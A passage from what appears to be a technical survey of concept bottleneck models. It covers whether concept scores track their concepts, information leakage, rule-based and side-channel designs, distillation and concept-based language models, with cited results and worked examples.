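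Feature attribution estimates how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods. LIME runs many altered copies of the input through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. SHAP averages how much the output changes when a feature is added to different combinations of the other features.

A concept activation vector is a direction in a model's activation space that represents a concept. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models use such vectors to compute their concept scores. As an explanation, the vector shows whether the output for a class would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

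Methods that explain a finished network do not reduce its accuracy. However, they estimate from outside what the network computed, and two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept scores are a step in the computation, because the label predictor receives only those scores. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) adds that concepts show what a model detects in an image, whereas older methods only show which parts of the image it uses.

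Concept activation vectors also depend on the network having learned the concept without being trained to. Koh and colleagues tested this with probes, which predict concepts from weighted sums of a black box's activations. The probes mispredicted 9% of the bird attributes, compared with 3% for a bottleneck model. On the knee x-rays, the best probe had an average error of 0.68 on the graded findings, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and its correlation with the radiologists' grades was 0.72, compared with 0.84. Probes on a self-explaining neural network, a design that encourages interpretable activations without specifying concepts in advance, also had an average error of 0.68 on the knee x-rays.

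The comparison favours the bottleneck models, because all their layers were trained on the concept labels, while a probe can only reweight the features a finished network has already learned. A correlation of 0.72 also means that the black box had learned a good deal about bone spurs and joint narrowing on its own. But Koh and colleagues point out that even with a perfect probe, nobody would know how to edit the activations to change one concept and nothing else. Without such an edit, it is hard to test whether the prediction depended on that concept.

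### Whether a score tracks its concept

Concept accuracy, the usual evidence that a score tracks its concept, measures how often the two agree on test images, but not how the concept predictor arrives at the score. In the bird data, all images of a species share the same concept labels, so a network could predict the wing label correctly by recognising the species from its head. Testing would not reveal this, because the same heads and wings also occur together in the test photographs.

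Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, drew saliency maps for individual concept scores, using photographs whose concepts the models had predicted correctly. The maps for wing pattern covered the entire bird. The maps for leg colour missed the leg with all three saliency methods, and joint and independent training gave the same result. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly concluded from maps for sparrows that the models could make a prediction about a part, such as the bill, without visual information from that part.

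These maps are post-hoc explanations themselves, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. A more direct test is to change the image and measure how the scores respond. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it. They blacked out one region at a time and computed the average of

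$$\big|\, g_j(x \text{ with a region blacked out}) - g_j(x) \,\big|,$$

where g_j is the score for concept j. If the score depends on the right pixels, this number should be large when the patch covers the concept's own region and close to zero when it covers an unrelated one. On the birds, it was 0.113 for the relevant region and 0.107 for irrelevant ones. A Label-Free model scored 0.053 and 0.052. On photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the gap was wider, at 0.144 and 0.095.

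Raman and colleagues also trained networks on drawings of triangles and squares in fixed positions, where the shape in one position gives no clue to the shape in another. Every network reached perfect concept accuracy, but an algorithm that searched for the most disruptive pixels outside a shape's position could still change the shape's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. This was a severe test because the search could use pixel values that no real drawing would contain. Ordinary black patches changed the scores of a seven-layer network by 0.500 when they covered the relevant shape and by only 0.052 when they covered another one, which is roughly how a reliable concept detector should behave.

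The difference between the birds and the shapes suggests that the training data are largely responsible. Raman and colleagues prove a result that shows why. Suppose that s known facts about other concepts each give away the value of a further concept with a probability of at least 1 − α, and that each of these clues appears in at least a share β of the images. A predictor that uses only the clues can then have an error of at most

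$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the chance that none of them appears. With ten clues that are each 98% reliable and each appear in 30% of the images, the limit is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.048. A score could therefore be right 95% of the time without depending on any pixels that show the concept it is named for.

If this is the cause, labels that vary from image to image should help. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with 10,000 synthetic pictures of three playing cards, using the cards as concepts to predict the poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive saliency on the right card, compared with a third if it were spread evenly. When every hand of a given type contained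 the same three cards, the saliency for most concepts did not match their card. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could not learn from the training data which name belonged to which card. It did learn to find the four of clubs, which appeared with different cards. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in both conditions, so it did not reveal this difference.

Better labels have helped less on real birds. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares a model trained on species-wide labels with one trained on labels for individual photographs. The comparison covers only cases where the concept is present, the body part is visible and the model is right. In a test of telling nearby body parts apart, the first model scored 0.519, which is close to chance, and the second scored 0.569. Tails and legs remained hard to locate even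 with the better labels.

The broadest recent check, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), measured six kinds of concept-based model on three datasets in which people had marked the relevant parts. The table shows the share of positive saliency that fell inside the marked part. Grad-CAM draws a coarse map from a late layer of the network, guided Grad-CAM sharpens it with pixel-level detail, and input × gradient multiplies each pixel by its effect on the score. The concept accuracies leave out one of the six models, which was much less accurate on two of the datasets.

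| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 95–96% | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet (parts of objects and animals) | 98–99% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part (smaller parts) | 96–97% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

The choice of saliency method can more than double the figure for birds, so no single percentage is strong evidence. Small parts also lower the percentages automatically, since a map spread evenly over the image would put only 5% of its saliency on a part that fills 5% of the image. Alshami and colleagues therefore add a test that doesn't use saliency maps, with synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute of a species, such as its wing colour, is replaced with another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and the absence of the old one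 in 50% to 61%. These results would be expected if the networks had memorised the list of attributes for each species.

Builders can train a network to use the right part of an image for each concept if they have images with those regions marked. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a model that learns from both marked regions and concept labels. For regions that cover less than 1% of the image, its hit rate was 83.8%, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other models. The same design without region training was much worse at locating concepts. Someone has to mark where each concept is, which adds to the cost of labelling.

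A concept score based on the wrong region of an image can be correct without explaining the prediction. An ornithologist who recognises a species can usually state the colour of its tail correctly even when a branch hides it. But if a network infers the tail colour from the species in this way, the tail colour cannot be its reason for predicting that species. The inference also fails for an unusual bird, which is when a user would most want to check the tail. The argument that the region doesn't matter if the score is right is stronger for concepts such as overall body size, which have no local region and to which these tests do not apply.

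Even when a concept score is well localised, we cannot see why the model assigned it, because the concept predictor is still a black box. The explanation covers only how the scores lead to the prediction.

### Following the step from scores to label

When a single layer of weights connects the concept scores to the label, anyone can retrace that step by multiplying and adding, as in the invented knee example, though this is laborious when there are many concepts. If the scores are logits, an absent concept has a negative score. Multiplying it by a negative weight gives a positive number, so the concept's absence counts in favour of the label.

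But a weighted sum cannot express every relationship between concepts and labels. Debot and colleagues used a task in which a model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts. A first digit of 4 makes the sum 9 only if the second digit is 5. Each digit from 0 to 9 occurs in exactly one of the pairs that add up to 9, so there is no reason to give one digit a higher weight than another. A weighted sum got none of the answers right on a measure that counts an answer as correct only if the yes or no for every possible sum is correct.

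A small neural network can learn such combinations, and many builders use one as the label predictor, but this puts a second black box behind the readable scores. A user can still change one score for one x-ray and see how the prediction responds, which Debot and colleagues call local interpretability. But nobody can say in advance how the model will treat every possible combination of findings. A decision tree, which asks a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, is readable as a whole, but backpropagation cannot train it together with the concept predictor.

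Debot and colleagues propose a memory of logical rules instead. Each rule assigns every concept one of three roles: it must be present, it must be absent, or it is irrelevant. The model learns the rules during training and stores them in a rulebook that anyone can print out. For a new input, the concept predictor estimates the concepts, a separate neural network called the selector gives each rule a probability, and the program checks the rules against the concepts. The probability of the label is

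$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x) \prod_i r_{si}(x),$$

where p(s | x) is the selector's probability for rule s. The factor r_si is the score of concept i if rule s requires the concept, one minus that score if the rule forbids it, and 1 if the concept is irrelevant.

In an invented example, the label is "apple" and the scores are 0.9 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.8 for round. Rule A requires red and round and ignores green, so it comes to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Rule B requires green and round and forbids red, so it comes to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008. If the selector gives rule A a probability of 0.9 and rule B 0.1, the result is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.008, or about 65%.

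The rules that Debot and colleagues obtained are short enough to read. On restaurant reviews, one rule predicts a negative review if none of the food, the ambience and the noise level is good. On coloured digits, the model learned that colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is even. A program can also check the whole rulebook before anyone uses the model. On photographs of celebrities, every rule for wavy hair that could be satisfied required the person not to be bald, so the model is guaranteed never to report wavy hair when its bald concept is on.

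The table compares the rule memory with other label predictors. For the middle column, Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1.

| Label predictor | Sum of two digits | Sum without the concepts for 0 and 1 | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| Small neural network | 97.4% | 72.5% | 83.7% |
| Decision tree | 96.7% | 77.6% | 83.2% |
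| Rule memory | 97.3% | 94.7% | 85.1% |

The weighted sum's 45.2% on reviews varied widely between runs. The rule memory's 94.7% in the middle column is more important. Without concepts for 0 and 1, every concept is off for both digits, so a predictor that receives only concepts cannot tell them apart. The missing information must come through the selector, which reads the raw image and is therefore a side channel.

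Debot and colleagues show that the selector can produce any answer, whatever the concepts are, if the rulebook contains a rule that is always true, a rule that requires every concept and a rule that forbids every concept. The selector answers yes by picking the rule that is always true, and no by picking whichever of the other two is false for the current scores. This is why the method can in theory match any black box. To discourage such rulebooks, the researchers add a training term that favours rules resembling the concepts of the positive examples they apply to. A printed rulebook therefore accurately shows what the model can conclude from the concepts, but the choice of rule for a particular patient remains as opaque as the concept scores.

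### Whether the choice of concepts matters

Many recent models compute each concept score as a weighted sum of an image network's activations, and each label's total as a weighted sum of the concept scores. The Label-Free method does both. Let a be the list of activations, W_c the table of weights that produces the concept scores c, and W_f the table of weights in the label predictor. The totals for the labels are then

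$$W_f\, c = W_f\,(W_c\, a) = (W_f W_c)\, a = W a.$$

Multiplying two tables of weights gives another table of weights, W, so the whole model is a single weighted sum of the activations, just like the last layer of an ordinary black box.

A toy network with two activations, a₁ and a₂, shows what this means for the concept names. Suppose a black box computes the total for "robin" as 3a₁ + a₂. A concept-based model has the scores "red breast" = a₁ + a₂ and "short bill" = a₁ − a₂. With weights of 2 and 1, its total is 2(a₁ + a₂) + (a₁ − a₂) = 3a₁ + a₂, the same as the black box's. Another model has the scores "contract" = 2a₁ and "senate" = a₁ + a₂. With weights of 1 and 1, its total is also 3a₁ + a₂. The two concept-based models therefore give the same total for every photograph, even though the second model's concept names have nothing to do with birds.

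*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested concepts unrelated to the photographs on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One concept list contained random strings of letters, and the other contained words from an encyclopedia article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes" and "fifth". A vision-language model supplied target scores for both lists, since it can compute a similarity between any photograph and any text, even meaningless text. With either list, the linear models classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly, compared with 91.3% for a classifier that worked directly on the same activations.

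The algebra does not quite prove Tapli and colleagues' claim that the concept layer is redundant. With fewer concepts than activations, W_f W_c cannot equal every possible W, so the concept list limits the model somewhat. A penalty that leaves only a few non-zero weights per class limits it further. This is consistent with the Label-Free method's large loss of accuracy on birds when De Santis and colleagues allowed it only about five concepts per class.

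One reply to the argument as a whole is that if the "red breast" score really tracks red breasts, then this score did contribute two-thirds of the weight in the robin's total, even if someone could rewrite the same total in Roman terms. The reply is sound, but it makes the explanation depend entirely on whether the scores track their concepts. Task accuracy is no evidence that they do, since the nonsense model is accurate too.

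To fix this, Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear function, ReLU, between two layers of weights in the concept predictor, so that the tables of weights no longer multiply into one. With random strings as concepts, accuracy on ImageNet100 then fell by roughly 25 percentage points and varied more from run to run. The choice of concepts now matters, though not as much as one might hope. Models with relevant concepts were right more than 80% of the time, so even after a 25-point loss, the models with random strings were far above the 1% expected from guessing.

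They also suggest checking a concept list before training by measuring how evenly the response to an image is spread over the 100 concepts that respond most. A perfectly even spread gives 4.61, the natural logarithm of 100, and lower values mean that a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts scored 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On the bird images, the human-chosen attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49, so the vision-language model's response was only slightly more selective for real bird attributes than for legal vocabulary.

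Schmalwasser and colleagues explain why so much information survives a meaningless concept layer. A network's activations may form a list of hundreds of numbers, but for real images they tend to vary in far fewer independent ways. Suppose there are m such ways, so that a = Uz for a fixed table U and a short list z of m numbers. Let the "concepts" be random weighted sums of the activations passed through a reversible function such as tanh, giving c = tanh(Pa) with random weights P. If there are at least m of these concepts, then in general

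$$a = U\,(PU)^{\dagger} \tanh^{-1}(c),$$

where the dagger marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised way to undo a table of weights. A label predictor can thus reconstruct the original activations and classify the image from those. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that post-hoc models with real concept lists only marginally outperformed random weights with the same number of scores.

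This recovery works even though the function is non-linear, so non-linearity alone does not force a model to use its concepts. However, the label predictor must be flexible enough to reverse the function. A single weighted sum cannot do this exactly, and ReLU cannot be reversed at all, which may be why Tapli and colleagues' design resists nonsense better.

Schmalwasser and colleagues looked for concept scores that help the label predictor but don't measure the concepts they are named after. They used artificial pictures of single objects in 36 classes, where shape, colour and texture determine the class, and replaced the learned label predictor with the correct rule. If the scores for concepts such as "red" and "square" measure those concepts, this rule must give the right class.

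| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned label predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Example images that look very different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

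The learned label predictor hides every failure in the table. The last row also shows how concept accuracy can mislead. Grounding DINO often missed properties that were present, but most properties are absent from any one picture, so a detector that usually reports "absent" will be right most of the time. Because the rule depends on the properties that are present, it did hardly better than guessing.

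Even if a model depends on its concepts, another model may predict equally well from different ones. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ten models together, with a penalty for giving similar concept scores. They kept only models within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model in both task and concept accuracy. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with human-labelled attributes, these models used different concepts to predict "beaver". One relied mostly on the absence of attributes such as stripes and the ability to fly. Another gave weight to chewing teeth and small size, and a third mainly to the absence of hands.

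Feng and colleagues used SHAP to list the ten most important concepts for each model. The combined list had 59 concepts, whereas it would have had 10 if all the models had used the same ones. The penalty explains only part of this variety, because models trained in the ordinary way from different random starting weights had a combined list of 43.

Each explanation may still correctly report what its own model used. But if a model's grade depended mainly on joint narrowing, that does not show that the bone spurs in the x-ray were uninformative, because an equally accurate model might have used them instead. The choice between such models can also affect how well predictions work for different groups of people. Feng and colleagues compared ten models that predicted wavy hair in photographs of celebrities with similar accuracy. They measured how often each model recognised wavy hair in younger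 and older people, and the gap between the two age groups ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points across the models. Someone who trains only one model would not know how its gap compares with those of similarly accurate alternatives.

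## Whether the concepts hold enough information to match a black box

The label predictor of a concept bottleneck model receives only concept scores. Even if every score were correct, its accuracy would depend on how much information the concepts contain about the task label, which information theory can measure. Similarly, a doctor who grades a knee from a checklist of ten findings will sometimes be less accurate than a colleague who can see the whole x-ray, because the checklist may omit something that matters.

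### Mutual information and sufficiency

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If half the knees in a clinic are severely arthritic, the uncertainty about whether any one knee is severe is one bit. Suppose all the severe knees and none of the others have a narrowed joint. Learning whether the joint is narrowed then removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information between narrowing and severity is one bit. If narrowing were equally common in both groups, the mutual information would be zero.

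For a concept bottleneck model, the important quantity is how much the input X adds about the task label Y for someone who already knows the true concepts C. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that most concept-based models rest on an implicit assumption that this quantity is close to zero:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0.$$

If it is zero, Y is independent of X once C is known, and the concepts are sufficient. Even sufficient concepts may leave the label uncertain. Two radiologists may give the same x-ray different grades, so some uncertainty remains whatever information a model has. The concepts are still sufficient if the x-ray would not reduce that uncertainty further.

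Insufficient concepts limit a model's accuracy, as an invented example shows. In this example, 30% of x-rays share one concept pattern, a narrowed joint without bone spurs. Of these, 60% have the task label "severe" and 40% "moderate". A label predictor that receives only the true concepts must give all these x-rays the same label. The best label is "severe", which is wrong for 40% of them. The predictor's overall error is therefore at least 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, even if it makes no mistakes on the other 70% of x-rays, and a larger network or more training data would not lower this minimum.

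Whether a black box can do better depends on why the labels split. If the moderate knees differ in some visible way that the concept list omits, a black box can learn the difference and avoid the 12% error. In that case, the concepts lack 0.29 bits per x-ray on average, because a 60/40 split has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits and affects 30% of the x-rays. But if the split comes from inconsistent grading that doesn't correspond to anything in the image, the black box has the same minimum error of 12%, and the concepts hold enough information to match it.

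This limit applies to true concept labels. Soft scores can differ between two x-rays with the same true concepts, so a real bottleneck model can exceed the limit through leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually insufficient. A model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if nobody thought to include scales, and builders rarely know in advance every property a task will need. Labelling many concepts for every training image is also expensive. Models that use longer concept lists generated by language models still tend to be less accurate than black boxes.

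### Knees and birds in 2020

The first systematic comparison, by Koh and colleagues, gave different results for its two datasets. The knee errors below are root-mean-square errors on a grading scale from 0 to 3. This kind of average gives large mistakes extra weight. The multi-task network also learns the concepts but has no bottleneck.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
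| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Multi-task network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the black box. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the concepts should be close to sufficient for predicting it. Bird species, however, are not defined by the 112 attributes, and a photograph contains many other cues to the species.

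The multi-task network helps to separate the effect of learning the concept labels from the effect of the bottleneck. It outperformed the black box on both datasets, so learning the concept labels improved the predictions even without a bottleneck. For the knees, adding a bottleneck did not worsen the predictions. For the birds, the multi-task network misclassified 16.2% of the photographs and the joint bottleneck model 19.9%, which suggests that restricting the label predictor to the concept scores increased the error by more than learning the concept labels reduced it.

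Koh and colleagues also retrained the models on smaller samples. The sequential model trained on about a quarter of the knee data was as accurate as a black box trained on all of it. On the birds, the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the black box when data were scarce, and the independent and sequential models were less accurate at every sample size.

In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) found that concept-based models had a similar advantage on small samples when GPT-3 wrote the concepts and CLIP matched them to the images. They compared these models on 11 datasets with linear probes, which predict the task label from a weighted sum of a black box's activations. The concept-based models were 11.7% more accurate with one training image per class, and the two were comparable with more images.

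These savings matter most where new examples are hard to obtain. Koh and colleagues give the example of a medical study in which each additional training example requires another invasive procedure. It may be much easier to ask a doctor who already has to read the image to record a few findings as well.

### Why concepts can reduce the need for data

To explain the knee result, Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case. The input x is a list of d random numbers. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The black box predicts the label from x with one regression. The independently trained bottleneck model uses one regression to predict the concepts from x and another to predict the label from the concepts.

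Both models make some errors that no predictor could avoid, because noise is unpredictable. The comparison therefore concerns excess error, the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds the lowest possible value. With a large number n of training examples, the excess errors are approximately as follows:

- The black box has to estimate d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise, which gives an excess error of about d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n.
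- The bottleneck model's first regression has to cope only with the concept noise, which contributes about dσ_C²/n. Its second regression has to cope with the label noise but has only k weights to estimate, which contributes at most about kσ_Y²/n.

Dividing the bottleneck model's excess error by the black box's gives the bound:

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck model}}{\text{excess error of the black box}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

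Suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 input numbers, with σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1. The bound is then (0.1 + 0.01)/(0.1 + 1) = 0.10, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the black box's excess error. Since excess error falls in proportion to 1/n, the black box would need about ten times as many examples to match it. Swapping the two variances raises the bound to 0.91, which almost eliminates the advantage. Concepts therefore save the most data when there are few of them and their labels are much less noisy than the task label.

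This analysis assumes that the concepts are sufficient, since in it the input affects the label only through them. If they are insufficient, the bottleneck model also has an error that more data cannot remove, like the 12% in the earlier example. It should then be more accurate than the black box when examples are scarce, but fall behind as examples are added. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with the first half of this pattern. The knee model kept its lead even with all the data, as one would expect if its concepts are close to sufficient.

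### Birds on changed backgrounds

The two kinds of model can also be compared on images that differ from those they were trained on. A black box may learn to recognise a seabird by the water behind it, and then fail on a photograph taken on land. Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts protect against this. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. Each species had its own randomly chosen type of place in the training images, but they shuffled the assignment for the test images, so a species of cuckoo that had always appeared on a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop.

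The black box misclassified 63% of the test images, compared with 48% for the joint and independent bottleneck models and 50% for the sequential model. Koh and colleagues attribute the bottleneck models' lower error to the fact that many species share each concept. Black wings, for example, appear against dozens of backgrounds in the training images, so the background is a poor predictor of black wings even though it predicts the species perfectly.

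The protection was partial, as the joint model's error was still more than twice its 19.9% on ordinary photographs. The errors in the concept scores also roughly doubled, to about 7%. A network could still recognise the species from the background and use that to reproduce the species-wide concept labels.

Koh and colleagues warn that the gain in robustness depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use, and they would not expect it from an arbitrary list of concepts. If the list for the birds had included "near water", for example, the concept scores would have depended on the background.

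### Concept embeddings

When the concepts are insufficient, a builder can widen the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace the single number for each concept with a vector, a short list of numbers. For every concept i, the network computes two vectors from the image: one to represent the concept as present, ĉᵢ⁺, and one to represent it as absent, ĉᵢ⁻. A small function, shared by all the concepts, turns each pair into a concept score p̂ᵢ between 0 and 1. The score then sets the proportions in which the two vectors are mixed:

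$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}.$$

Suppose the "striped chest" vectors for one photograph are (2, 1) for present and (0, −1) for absent, and the score is 0.9. The mixture is 0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (1.8, 0.8). The label predictor receives the mixtures for all the concepts, joined into one list. In one experiment with 28 bird attributes and vectors of length 16, it received 448 numbers instead of 28. To correct a score, a user sets it to 1 or 0, which replaces the mixture with the "present" or "absent" vector. During training, the program makes these corrections at random for about a quarter of the scores, so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

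The added capacity matters most when the concepts don't fully determine the label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built an artificial task around two hidden arrows. Each concept records whether one hidden arrow points the same way as its own reference arrow, but the label is whether the two hidden arrows point the same way. The vector models, which included concept embeddings and a side-channel design, were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than models with one number per concept. On photographs of celebrities with 6 yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes, the concept embedding model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. The true values of six yes-or-no concepts can form only 64 combinations, so a label predictor given only those values could predict at most 64 of the 256 classes.

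The rest of the information must come from the vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the mutual information between the bottleneck and the input during training. It rose steadily in concept embedding models but tended to fall in models with one number per concept. This explains the embedding models' higher accuracy, but it also means that a reader who sees a score of 0.9 does not see most of what the label predictor received. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* confirms that these models' predictions cannot be reconstructed from the scores alone.

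### Side channels

A side channel carries the missing information separately, for example through extra unnamed neurons, and leaves each named score as a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the birds with only 22 of the attributes. A strict bottleneck model, trained independently, identified 47.6% of the species correctly. A model with 500 extra unnamed neurons identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the strict model's.

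With a side channel, the user can no longer explain the whole prediction from the concept scores. Corrections to a score may also lose their effect, because the side channel can carry its own estimate of that concept. The 500-neuron model avoided this with an extra training term that rewards correct predictions when every named score has its true value.

This term also affected which inputs the label predictor relied on. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the side-channel model with the five largest in the strict model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two strict models trained from different random starting weights. Without the term, only 2.0 were the same. So a model with a large side channel can still use the named concepts much as a strict model does, though the five largest weights per species are only part of the computation.

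Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat reliance on the side channel as something a builder should set deliberately. They describe the existing designs as special cases of one probabilistic model and add a training penalty that grows with this reliance. A stronger penalty makes the prediction depend more on the named concepts, with some loss of accuracy. They also show that a complicated label predictor can be hard to interpret even when it barely uses the side channel.

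Espinosa Zarlenga sees little reason to prefer the strict model when the concepts are insufficient, because no model can then explain the label fully in terms of the concepts, and the one with the side channel is at least accurate. However, the strict model's scores account for its entire prediction, even if that prediction is often wrong because the concepts omit something. With a side channel, a correct prediction may depend little on the concepts, and users cannot tell from the scores alone when this has happened. A user who mainly wants correct answers may reasonably accept that, but someone who has to justify each decision may not.

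### Distillation from a black box

In distillation, a black-box teacher helps train a concept-based student. A task label gives only the right answer, such as "robin". The teacher's percentages, such as 70% for robin, 25% for thrush and almost nothing for penguin, also show which species look alike. The student learns to match these percentages as well as the task labels. It gains no extra inputs, so the bottleneck stays as narrow as before.

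Tapli and colleagues used a single layer of weights on an image network's activations as the teacher. On ImageNet100, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the teacher. On Places365, which has 365 scene categories, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the teacher. Distillation closed about a third of the gap between student and teacher on ImageNet100 and about an eighth on Places365.

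A teacher can help the student make better use of its concept scores, but it cannot supply information that the scores lack. If two photographs have identical scores, the student must give them the same answer, even if the teacher's percentages for them differ. The student may also learn the teacher's mistakes, as Stammer and colleagues warn about their own teacher-guided method. Tapli and colleagues leave open whether distilled models' concept scores contain information about the label beyond what the concepts describe.

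### The remaining gap on images

The gap on ImageNet100 also depends on which vision-language model supplies the target values for the concept scores. The distillation experiment used SAIL. Tapli and colleagues then tried CLIP, FLAIR and SigLIP, combining each with four image networks. SAIL gave the lowest accuracy with all four networks, and SigLIP gave the highest with all but DINOv2, where CLIP did slightly better.

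| Image network | Black box | Concept-based, best source of scores | Concept-based, SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 89.3% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | 93.6% |

The gap is 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points with the best source and 3.0 to 5.7 points with SAIL. Both columns use the same concept names, so missing names cannot explain the difference. It must come from the scores. Either some vision-language models measure the named properties better, or their scores carry more unnamed information about the class.

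Other results from 2026 also range from no accuracy gap to a clear one. Stammer and colleagues' models matched or beat their teacher models on most image datasets and came within about two points on the others. De Santis and colleagues' models, which were limited to about five concepts per class, were 3 to 7 points less accurate than black boxes.

Limits on the number of concepts per prediction account for some of these gaps. In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues reported 43.7% accuracy on Places365 for their Label-Free model and 48.6% for the black box. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 65.1% and 70.1%. But when they limited the black box's final layer, which uses unnamed neurons instead of concepts, to 25 to 35 weights per class, as in their own model, its accuracy fell to 38.5% on Places365 and 58.3% on CIFAR-100, below the concept-based model on both datasets.

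A small gap does not prove that the true concepts are sufficient. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* tests sufficiency more directly by training three kinds of classifier to name the species without the images, using only the attributes that crowdworkers recorded for each photograph. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, whereas widely used concept-based models exceed 70%.

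The 37.5% is not a strict limit, because the crowdworkers made mistakes and a yes-or-no label cannot record that a wing is faintly striped. But the difference of more than 30 points is large, and at least some of it probably comes from information missing from the recorded attributes.

### Concepts in language models

Text classification resembles the image tasks, since a review or an abstract gets one label from a short list. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to add a concept layer and a single layer of weights to any pretrained language model. The resulting classifiers matched the accuracy of black boxes, and Stammer and colleagues' text models came very close.

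Concepts are less easily sufficient for generating text. A language model predicts one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Knowing that a passage is about state elections and has a formal tone barely narrows down the next token, which also depends on grammar, names and the preceding words. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* reports that its text-generating models, too, performed as well as black boxes. The company Guide Labs has since trained language models with concepts from scratch, rather than adding concepts to a pretrained model, and has given them unnamed parts to carry information that the named concepts miss.

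Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain the design. An ordinary language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and its output layer computes a total for every possible next token from h. Guide Labs puts a concept module between the two. From h, the module computes scores k_i for named concepts and u_j for unnamed ones. Each concept has a learned vector, K_i or U_j, and the module builds a new hidden state from them:

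$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

The output layer receives only this sum. It computes each token's total as a weighted sum, so the total splits exactly into one contribution per concept. If a concept has a score of 0.5 and its vector's dot product with the output weights for "ballot" is 4, the concept adds 2 to the total for "ballot".

Training combines four losses. The first is the usual one for predicting tokens. The second teaches the named concepts from labels that mark which concepts occur somewhere in a passage, but not where. If p_t is a concept's score at token t, its score for the whole passage is

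$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t).$$

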